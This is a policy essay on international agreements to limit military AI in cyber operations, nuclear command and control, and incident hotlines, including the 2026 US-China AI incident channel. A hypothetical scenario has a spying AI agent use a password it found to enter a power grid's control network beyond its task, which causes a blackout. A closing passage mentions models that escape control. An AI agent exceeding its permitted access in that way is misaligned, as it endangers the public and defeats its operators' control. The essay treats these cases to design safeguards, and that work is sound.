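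The ban on pre-positioning deals with that fear directly. It also lets a victim discover a violation by searching its own networks, before any damage is done. It is the hardest to get states to accept because it also forbids some spying. Sanger reported that hidden code in foreign networks can be vital to planning a covert or wartime attack, and that China had planted a lot of it in American networks. The United States and China would therefore both be giving up something they value.

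Suppose that during peacetime, one country sends an AI agent to copy contracts from another country's power company. The agent finds a password that also opens the control network and goes in to look for more files. Its searches overload an old controller, safety equipment disconnects a substation, and 80,000 homes lose power for five hours on a January night. Nobody ordered the outage, and the agency that sent the agent may learn of it from the news.

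| Clause | Is the blackout a breach? | When could the victim have known? | What the spying state would argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage ever | Yes, because the clause covers effects and does not mention intent | When the lights went out | That the company's equipment failed by itself |
| No damage in peacetime | Yes, unless a war had begun | When the lights went out | The same, or in a crisis that the peace had already ended |
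| No pre-positioning | Yes, from the moment the agent entered the control network | Possibly days earlier | That it was only collecting intelligence |

Under the UN norm, the blackout would probably not be a violation, because the damage was not intentional. Elliott's clause would also excuse it, both for that reason and because five hours is hardly "long-lasting". As more agents work without supervision, rules that depend on intent will excuse more of the harm they do. As with the patrol boat sunk by mistake, intent should affect only how strongly the victim responds.

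A small change in the story defeats the ban on pre-positioning. If the agent had stayed in the office network and the company had cut the power itself as a precaution, nobody would have entered a control system. Colonial Pipeline did something like this in 2021, when it stopped its pipeline after criminals had locked its business computers. The best text therefore combines two of the clauses:

"Neither of us will enter the systems that control listed equipment, for any purpose. Neither of us will disrupt that equipment by any cyber operation. Each of us is responsible for the actions of its software, including actions that no person ordered."

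This rule would bar intruders from the systems that control critical infrastructure, whatever their purpose, so the victim would not have to guess their intent. A spy agency could still read the company's emails, but it would have to build its AI agents so that they cannot use a password they find there to enter the control systems. Intelligence services will object, and they would be more likely to accept the rule for a short list of reactors, dams and hospitals than for all 16 US critical infrastructure sectors.

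The rule does not settle what to do during an accidental blackout. The country that sent the agent knows what went wrong and could help restore power, but calling the power company would mean admitting to espionage. The victim, seeing an intruder in its control network and a city without power, has good reason to assume the blackout was deliberate. A clause stating that a warning or an offer of help is not an admission of guilt would make such a call a little more likely.

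### Duties to defend

Pawlak and Géry propose a treaty that would mainly oblige states to protect their own infrastructure. It would include security standards for the companies that run that infrastructure, help for countries under attack, and regular reports on what each government has done. Pawlak and Géry do not rule out prohibitions, but expect more resistance to them.

The best argument for a duty to defend infrastructure, rather than a ban on attacking it, is that a ban has to define "critical infrastructure", and states may treat anything left out as a permitted target. A duty to defend can let each government choose what to protect. Governments have a reason to limit their lists, because every addition costs them money. Under a 2016 EU law, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, while Finland named almost 11,000 and then had to supervise them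 all.

A duty to defend also does not depend on attribution, because a government can show that its waterworks meet a standard without knowing who attacked them. Better defences also work against criminals, who are not bound by treaties between states. AI makes such a duty more useful, because an attacker that can try thousands of companies at once will find the ones with old software and weak passwords. A shared fund could help countries that cannot afford to protect themselves.

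The case for prohibitions is that defence alone leaves all the effort to the victims. Even in a country as rich as the United States, Volt Typhoon stayed inside companies' networks for years, and a patient state will probably always get in somewhere. Requiring companies to improve their security does not make it wrong for states to break in. Without a prohibition, the only agreed rule that a country can cite when it finds foreign hackers in its dams' computer systems is a voluntary norm against intentional damage, which does not cover entry. States also disagree about how existing law applies in cyberspace, and a narrow ban could settle some cases without resolving the wider disagreement.

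The two approaches fit together reasonably well. Duties to defend infrastructure suit a treaty with many members, perhaps negotiated through the new permanent UN forum on cybersecurity. A ban on entering control systems suits two or three rivals who agree on a short list of systems, since each could respond to a violation. Pawlak and Géry admit that the states most often linked to hostile cyber operations are the least likely to accept a court or arbitrator.

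Meanwhile, governments are moving towards offence. In July 2025 the US Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, mainly in the Pacific. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the Trump administration promised wider use of such operations and incentives for companies to disrupt hostile networks. Japan, long among the most cautious governments, passed a law in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces break into and disable foreign servers that hackers are using to attack the country.

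These governments reason that defence has failed and that attackers should face consequences. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objects in its *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* that a state that wants to break into networks has to keep some software flaws secret, which leaves everyone else exposed to them. It also warns that AI shortens the time available for human judgement, legal review and diplomacy. Both points are sound, although the companies would sell more security products under a policy of defence. Japan's law is aimed at servers taking part in an attack, but those servers often belong to innocent third parties whose machines the hackers have taken over, and these could include hospitals.

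## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and command systems

A state with nuclear weapons can promise that a person, rather than AI, will always decide whether to use them. It can also promise not to use AI to interfere with another state's nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Leaders have made several nonbinding versions of the first promise since 2022. The second remains a proposal, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted parts of it in the early 1970s.

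### Who has promised what

The oldest and broadest version of this pledge is in a 2022 UN working paper, in which the United States, Britain and France said they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the working paper does not mention AI. The pledge's most demanding word is "informing", because it extends human control beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand.

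The United States put almost the same words into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, as good practice for every government. The final version, issued that November, does not mention nuclear weapons, possibly because most of the governments that Washington wanted to sign have none.

The wording appeared again in September 2024 in the "blueprint for action" from the Seoul summit on military AI. According to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), the text called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. China did not sign the blueprint, but because the blueprint also covered much else, this does not prove that China objected to the nuclear clause.

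Two months later China accepted a narrower commitment. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This covers only the decision itself, so a government could still let AI detect the attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

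The statements from 2026 are vaguer still. When Xi visited Washington in September, he said that both countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control", but he was talking about AI in general, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, as summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the announced outcomes did not mention nuclear weapons.

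After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That clearly covers launching a nuclear weapon. But Bessent described the requirement as "a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and an officer who turns a key on a computer's instructions would meet it. A remark in a television interview is also a poor basis for accusing anyone of a breach later.

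Russia has joined none of these statements. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than a hundred states voted for it, and Russia and the United States voted against. The United States may have opposed it, despite its own statements in 2022 and 2024, because governments often prefer to describe their own nuclear practice rather than let states without nuclear weapons do so.

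### Would anyone hand over the decision?

One objection to the first promise is that no leader would let a machine start a nuclear war anyway. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found launch by algorithm relatively easy to disavow, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. If the objection is right, the promise is the kind of empty concession that Goldsmith criticised in cyberspace.

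The history of nuclear forces supports the objection only in part. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Russia apparently still operates. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers. But the officers would have had almost no information except the machine's report that their superiors were dead.

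North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command and control of those forces. This probably means that officers would carry out orders they already hold, but software could carry them out too. A few American analysts have also wanted more automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons were leaving a president so little time that the United States should consider an automated response.

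All three cases come from fear of a first strike that kills the leadership. A government might also automate to make a threat believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the public with a hypothetical crisis over Estonia, and found that a nuclear threat was more credible when an automated system would carry it out. People reading about a hypothetical crisis may not react as a cabinet would in a real one, but the logic is familiar from Schelling's writing on deterrence, where a driver who throws away his steering wheel wins a game of chicken unless the other driver has done the same.

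So the objection holds for the United States, Britain, France and probably China, which have made the promise in some form and have little wish to break it. It is weakest for Russia and North Korea, which have made no such promise. The promise is still worth having in writing. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures, but expects this to become more likely if no agreement or norm discourages it. He also warns that a state's rival may become dangerous merely because it believes the state has reduced human oversight.

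### One alert, from satellite to president

Keeping AI out of the steps that lead to a launch decision is harder than keeping it out of the decision itself. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who used to run Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting software, describes a nuclear decision as the end of a long process in which many systems depend on each other. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and these receive information from many more systems that have no nuclear task.

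A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. After officers have detected and assessed the launch, a president who wants to respond before the missile lands may have less than ten minutes left. The table shows a simplified version of how a single alert moves through the American system.

| Stage | What happens | Where AI could enter | What could go wrong |
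|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines | Software separates launches from fires and reflected sunlight | It has learned from simulated attacks, since there are no real ones |
| Confirmation | Radars track the missiles some minutes later | A model combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture | One mistake affects every source at once |
| Assessment | Officers state how sure they are that the attack is real | A model supplies a probability | Officers defer to the number |
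| Advice | Commanders brief the president on the options | A model drafts or ranks them | It leaves out waiting |
| Decision | The president chooses and proves his identity with a code | Nowhere, if he keeps the promise | He relies on everything above |
| Transmission | Crews receive the coded order, check it and launch | Software chooses the route for the message | An intruder blocks or imitates it |

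The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the fifth row. The 2022 wording also covers the first four, but an officer watching the screen while software does the work arguably counts as "human involvement".

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not trust the new system, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and radar operators had seen nothing. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds. If a program had already combined the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence estimate, Petrov would not have known that radar had detected nothing, and he might not have acted on his other two reasons for doubt.

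Alarms from two warning systems are much stronger evidence of an attack when the systems are kept separate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that each system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and never misses a real attack. If only one system has reported so far, and it sounds the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 1%. If both sound the alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is about 99%. But suppose the same AI model processes both feeds, and when it misreads one, it has a 10% chance of misreading the other in the same way. The chance that two alarms mean a real attack is then only about 9%. The president, who decides whether to launch, would see the same two alarms in either case.

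People also tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, especially when they are short of time. Specialists call this automation bias. Arms Control Today adds that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

AI could shape a nuclear launch decision weeks before any alert. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's intentions, and a planner might then base a list of nuclear options on the summary without knowing that AI wrote it. Shanahan thinks most people underestimate how immediate a risk such tools pose to nuclear decisions because the tools seem so distant from them. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An enemy could also use AI to corrupt those assessments, for instance by faking a recording of a general ordering forces to disperse.

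It is hard to tell how far AI has spread into nuclear command systems. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but that AI would remain subordinate to humans. A year later his successor said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Strategic Command also plans conventional operations and handles routine data, so this does not mean that AI is analysing data from warning satellites. Even so, a promise about the final launch order no longer covers most of what AI does there.

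### How AI could make the decision safer

The human record in nuclear warning leaves room for improvement. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the live computers of the American warning centre, and the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displayed number of incoming missiles change at random. Officers caught both errors within minutes by checking the sensors directly, but bomber crews had already started their engines. Software that compared the display with the raw sensor data might have caught the errors in seconds.

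Shanahan lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among the uses of AI that could stabilise relations between nuclear powers. Better warning could reassure a leader that no attack is coming, which is almost always the case. Faster processing could also give the leader more time to decide. If officers and their computers now take five of the available 12 minutes and AI cuts this to two, the president has 10 minutes instead of seven.

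The armed forces determine whether he gets those minutes, and they may prefer to use them to launch sooner. Cotton's phrase about accelerating decisions is discouraging. Shanahan concludes that the dangers of shortening decisions or reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

The safest arrangement would let AI cast doubt on an alarm but allow only people to raise the assessed likelihood of an attack. A program could flag that the radar data contradict the satellite data or that the pattern matches last month's exercise. But an enemy who found a way to fool the program could make a real attack look like an error. A country whose submarines can retaliate after a first strike can accept that risk. Accepting it is much harder for a country that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first half hour, and such a country is also the most likely to fire on a false alarm.

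Some uses of AI are dangerous no matter how well they work. Reliable AI for finding submarines and mobile missile launchers would threaten the forces a country counts on for retaliation, which would make its leaders more inclined to fire early. No version of the promise to keep AI out of launch decisions covers this use, because a person would still make every decision.

### Firebreaks and more time

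The head of the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball, calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. Writing in the association's journal, Arms Control Today, he proposes four steps. The major nuclear powers would:

- formally commit themselves to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement
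- hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation
- move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation
- agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

A firebreak in a forest is a treeless strip that stops a fire from spreading. In a command system, it could be a one-way data link that lets an AI model read from the warning network but send nothing into the network that carries launch orders. It could also be a rule in targeting software. In a war with China, a program that recommended thousands of targets in Iran could recommend a command bunker that also serves nuclear forces, without anyone noticing the nuclear connection. The rule would make the program hold back any such target until a senior officer who knew about that connection had approved it.

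States would not need to trust each other to install firebreaks, since each has its own reasons to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake. Generals will worry more about reliability, because they want nuclear weapons that always work when a leader orders them to and never work otherwise. Every new barrier helps prevent unintended use but makes the weapons somewhat less certain to work when ordered. A barrier between AI analysis and the launch network has almost no effect on that reliability, but generals would see one that automatically froze a system during an escalating war as a weakness, since an enemy might learn how to trigger it.

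More time would probably do more good than either of the first two steps. A president with six minutes to decide can be swayed by one wrong probability on a screen, but if he has a day, someone will call the radar station to check. A state that plans to wait until the first warheads have landed can therefore tolerate much worse AI, and much worse human judgement, than a state that plans to launch on warning. To adopt such a plan, however, a state has to believe its forces and leaders would survive the strike. The fourth step has failed repeatedly in Washington for reasons unrelated to AI.

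A drafter who wanted to go beyond the final order might write:

"Only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons. Before a warning of attack reaches that person, people will check it against two kinds of sensor that do not share software. Anyone who advises that person will state which parts of the advice AI produced."

The second and third sentences would be harder to agree on than the first because they would limit what governments do now. Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in the nuclear field than on most other nuclear or AI questions, and thinks that people overstate the obstacle of technical change. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. Because companies developed much of the technology for civilian customers, drafters could refer to published testing standards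 instead of secret ones, for example when defining "check". However, the commander's remark about AI being integral to his mission suggests that some of this adoption has not been slow.

### The non-interference rules of 1971 and 1972

The second promise goes back further, to September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Article 3 of the agreement, which has no end date, requires each country to notify the other immediately when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or when it sees "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", if either could create a risk of nuclear war.

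The article requires the victim of interference to report it but does not forbid the interference itself. This makes sense because when a radar stops working, its owner has to work out whether a component has failed, a third party is responsible or an attack has begun. Asking the rival at least gives it a chance to deny involvement before anyone acts on the worst explanation.

A real prohibition followed in May 1972, when each superpower promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other in both the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement limiting missiles. These means were mostly photographic satellites that each side used to count the other's silos and submarines. The two agreements also banned deliberate concealment that would hinder this counting, since both superpowers had accepted that each was safer if the other could see its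 forces.

This rule lasted for decades, and later treaties repeated it, including New START. The version that protected the counting of strategic weapons lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests is still in force and contains the same rule, but only for satellites and other equipment used to check compliance with that treaty.

The rule was easier to keep than a rule about AI would be. Both countries depended on such satellites, and each could have retaliated by blinding the other's. Each had only a few, and the owner would usually notice if one stopped working. The rule was also narrow. It protected equipment for checking treaties, but not the systems that warn of attack or carry launch orders.

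### A pledge to leave nuclear command alone

Colin Kahl has proposed that the United States and China pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control. This would go further than the 1971 agreement because it would forbid the interference itself. It would also address a nuclear-armed government's fear that its order to retaliate will not arrive. If leaders discover an intruder in the network that carries the order, they may send it while they still can.

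Limiting the pledge to AI weakens it, as it would weaken a pledge about hospitals. Leaders who find their warning network full of false data will care very little whether a person or a program put it there. Naming AI might still help politically, because leaders could then present the pledge as part of their talks on the technology. It would be better to name AI as one example of a forbidden method.

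"Interfere" is also too narrow if it leaves out spying, because the owner of a command network who finds an intruder has even more reason than a power company to assume the intruder is preparing an attack. Intelligence agencies will resist a rule against entry even more strongly than they would for power grids, since few secrets are more valuable to them than a rival's nuclear orders. The United States has also reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means before or just after launch, and it would be reluctant to accept wording that could later cover North Korea.

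One possible text is:

"Neither of us will enter, disrupt or send false information through the systems that carry the other's nuclear warnings and orders, by AI or any other means. Whichever of us finds signs of interference will tell the other at once."

The greatest difficulty is deciding which systems to keep AI out of. The infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States also detect conventional missiles. In January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile attack in time for most to take shelter. One family of American communications satellites carries both nuclear orders and ordinary battlefield messages. Shanahan writes that nuclear and other systems are even less clearly separated in some other nuclear-armed states. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the two versions may share commanders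 and communications.

In a war over Taiwan, China would therefore have a good military reason to blind the satellites that help American ships shoot down its conventional missiles. Washington could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. American forces would have an equally good reason to cut the networks that direct Chinese missiles at those ships, and Beijing could conclude that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Neither side would have intended a nuclear threat. India's 2025 strike on Nur Khan, near the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations, created a similar ambiguity, and Kimball counts it as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons.

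AI adds to this problem because an agent sent into a military network has to recognise the systems it must avoid, and no government labels the servers that carry its nuclear orders. Even if the agent's operators told it to stay out of nuclear systems, it could enter one that looked like any other server. A government could label these servers, but that would help a less scrupulous enemy find them.

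An agreement could fully protect every system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, but each side could then use those protected systems to fight a conventional war. Protecting only purely nuclear systems, such as the cables that run to missile silos, avoids this problem but leaves out the most important satellites. A third option is to separate the two functions. The US Space Force plans to replace its shared communications satellites with one set for nuclear orders and another for battlefield messages, and an agreement could then name the first set.

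The nuclear and conventional roles of warning satellites are harder to separate, because their sensors detect the heat of every rocket, whatever it carries. If the satellites help to shoot down a country's conventional missiles, that country will want to keep the right to blind them in a war. A treaty drafter can probably get them protected only until a war begins, but that would still cover the crisis beforehand, when losing their data is most likely to make someone think that the war has started.

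## Hotlines, advance notice and rules for incidents

A government that loses a ship or a satellite in a crisis has to work out whether its rival meant to attack. To help each other judge this, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, agreed on rules for their warships in 1972 and later gave each other notice of missile launches. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and open a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how the channel will work.

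### Three Cold War routines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. According to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a Center for a New American Security report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both governments concluded from the crisis that war might still come, but they wanted it to result from a deliberate decision, not an accident or a misunderstanding.

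The hotline they agreed on the following June was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. Each side typed in its own language, so translators could check the wording and nobody had to answer immediately. Operators tested the line every hour. Each government delivered coding tapes through its embassy, which made it very hard for anyone else to send a false message.

The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers tracking the planes might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. But two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military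 action unless Israel stopped fighting. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used it to send President Jimmy Carter an account of the invasion of Afghanistan that Carter considered false.

At sea, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at dangerously close range. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed in May 1972, gave captains specific rules:

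- A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Nobody may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Nobody may shine searchlights at the other side's bridge or launch objects towards its ships.
- Ships must use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres, and each side must give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger others.

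Complaints go through naval attachés. Once a year, officers from the two navies meet to review the past year's incidents, with little publicity.

Incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, according to the usually quoted figures, which are rough estimates from American naval officials. Better relations in the 1970s could explain some of the decline, but the number was still low after relations had turned hostile again, and the yearly meetings continued even after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement therefore probably helped. It did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow considered closed to them.

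Launch notices are the most routine of the three measures. Under the 1988 agreement, each country must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, whose staff work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats. The same centers handled more than 25,000 notifications under New START. Russia kept sending the launch notices when it suspended that treaty in 2023.

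Nobody can count the false alarms that these notices prevented, but a failure in 1995 suggests their value. Norway had told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

The record outside the Cold War is mixed. India and China had agreed on several measures to keep their border calm, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. At least 24 died in the worst clash. The two armies used clubs and stones, though, and mostly kept to their agreements not to use firearms. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably reduced the death toll.

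### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had similar arrangements since the 1990s, and several have failed when Washington tried to use them. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

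China also cancels regular talks to show displeasure. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended three sets of military talks with the United States, including the yearly meeting on safety at sea and in the air. It restored them more than a year later. The two countries had agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between late 2021 and late 2023, more than in the previous decade.

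This is partly because the two governments disagree about what makes these encounters dangerous. American officers want safer encounters near China's coast, while Chinese officers want fewer American ships and planes there. Chinese officials have compared safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. The Soviet navy had less reason to object to such rules, because it wanted to keep shadowing American carriers on the open ocean. Chinese officers probably also have less freedom to pick up a telephone before the party leadership has decided what to say. An unanswered call in the first hours may therefore mean only that the leadership is still deciding, but Washington cannot know this.

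### Rules for vessels without crews

A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre doubt that an autonomous system can, because it follows its programming even when circumstances have changed. If the system fires, the other side cannot tell whether the government that deployed it wanted it to. If it has lost its radio link, nobody can recall it after the leaders agree to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which armies fought because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

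Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggest marking such systems to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of certain areas.

The 1972 rules would need some changes. A warship's captain can call another ship's bridge by radio, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody on its bridge. "Far enough away" also relies on a sailor's judgement, so a fixed distance makes more sense for software than it did for captains. A drafter might write:

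"An uncrewed vessel will stay at least 1,000 metres from the other side's ships and will not aim a weapon or targeting radar at them. Its owner will ensure that a person who can stop the vessel answers any radio call to it within one minute."

The other side can observe all the behaviour this rule covers, so nobody has to inspect the software. But a captain who knows that an uncrewed vessel will always retreat could drive it out of a strait by sailing at it, much as a pedestrian can stop a self-driving car by stepping into the road. The distance rule therefore also has to bind crewed ships that approach uncrewed ones.

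A marking could be a light, a painted sign or a radio signal. The most useful kind would show a captain whether a person is steering the vessel, whether a person is supervising it, or whether it has lost contact with its owner. Because a vessel's level of autonomy can change, the signal would have to change with it, and a government could falsify it. Honest marking could also make seizure more likely by revealing that no one is aboard. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and Iran took two small American sailing drones in 2022, and neither would have seized a crewed ship as lightly. But the absence of a crew can also limit retaliation. After Iran shot down a large American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

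Closed areas are the simplest to monitor, because a vessel is either inside the area or outside it. They suit narrow straits and the waters around disputed reefs. A government may fear that keeping its vessels away from a reef would weaken its territorial claim, so the agreement should state that it does not affect anyone's claims.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

American and Chinese experts have discussed such measures since October 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University. In an essay from that dialogue, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, an uncrewed vessel misreads a frigate's turn (initiation) and rams the frigate (action), sailors die (effect), and the frigate's government decides what to do (response). Tests and rules of behaviour make the initiation less likely, while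 hotlines and agreed procedures mostly affect the response.

Sisson then asks which possible crises governments should deal with first. They could multiply the probability of each by its seriousness, count the foreseeable ways each could happen, or begin with the systems closest to military use. These methods can give opposite answers. A false warning of nuclear attack would be far more serious than a collision at sea, but collisions have many more possible causes, and uncrewed vessels are already in service. Sun Chenghao prefers to begin with systems that are nearly ready while watching for others that develop unexpectedly fast.

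Colin Kahl lists measures that he thinks neither country would regret, some of which deal directly with incidents. The two governments would:

- draw up a common list of the ways in which military AI fails
- exchange their principles for testing it, and documents about the process but no code
- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what they learned about safety
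- agree on a standard procedure for when an AI-enabled system does something unintended
- promise not to imitate each other's official communications with AI, and agree on ways to check that a message or voice is real.

Notice of exercises is the closest to the launch notices of 1988 and probably the easiest to start with, but it needs a narrower trigger than "AI-enabled" because Kahl himself expects AI to spread to almost every military system. The promise about fake communications addresses a danger that AI has made much worse. A forged call from an admiral could start a fight or persuade a captain not to defend his ship. The hotline's coding tapes are a good precedent because the recipient can check a message's origin with a key that the two sides exchanged beforehand, however convincing the voice sounds.

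Sun goes further in some respects. He wants advance notice when a country deploys an AI system, reports after its operations, and joint crisis simulations. He also proposes detailed logs of AI errors and technical checks in crisis channels, so that each side can tell a real failure from a hostile act. But he warns that technical agreements will stay fragile without political trust. Kahl hopes modest measures will help lay the foundation for a wider dialogue. History gives both some support. The superpowers signed the 1972 agreement while relations were improving, but it kept working after relations deteriorated.

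### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

An incident earlier in 2026 showed why a channel might be useful. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, summarises a CNN report based on four sources. During the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

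CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Neither government has connected the proposal to the cargo ship.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published the outcome in separate texts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The Chinese one keeps the term AI but is otherwise almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese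 government "in November 2026". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The published texts leave out nearly everything that an officer on duty would need to know:

- **What triggers an alert?** Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough. Wang reports a disagreement over who decides that something threatens national security, with China unwilling to let the United States define this alone.
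- **What must each side tell the other, and how soon?** 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the deadline, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report as open questions.
- **Who answers?** Bessent led the talks for the United States, but Wang notes that China had not clearly given anyone responsibility for the line. In mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

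The channel may not even cover weapons. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving each side's models, and the Chinese account mentions models that escape or get out of control. A drone that fires at a ship might instead fall under the military memorandum. If the two arrangements remain separate, officials could spend the first hour of a crisis deciding which to use.

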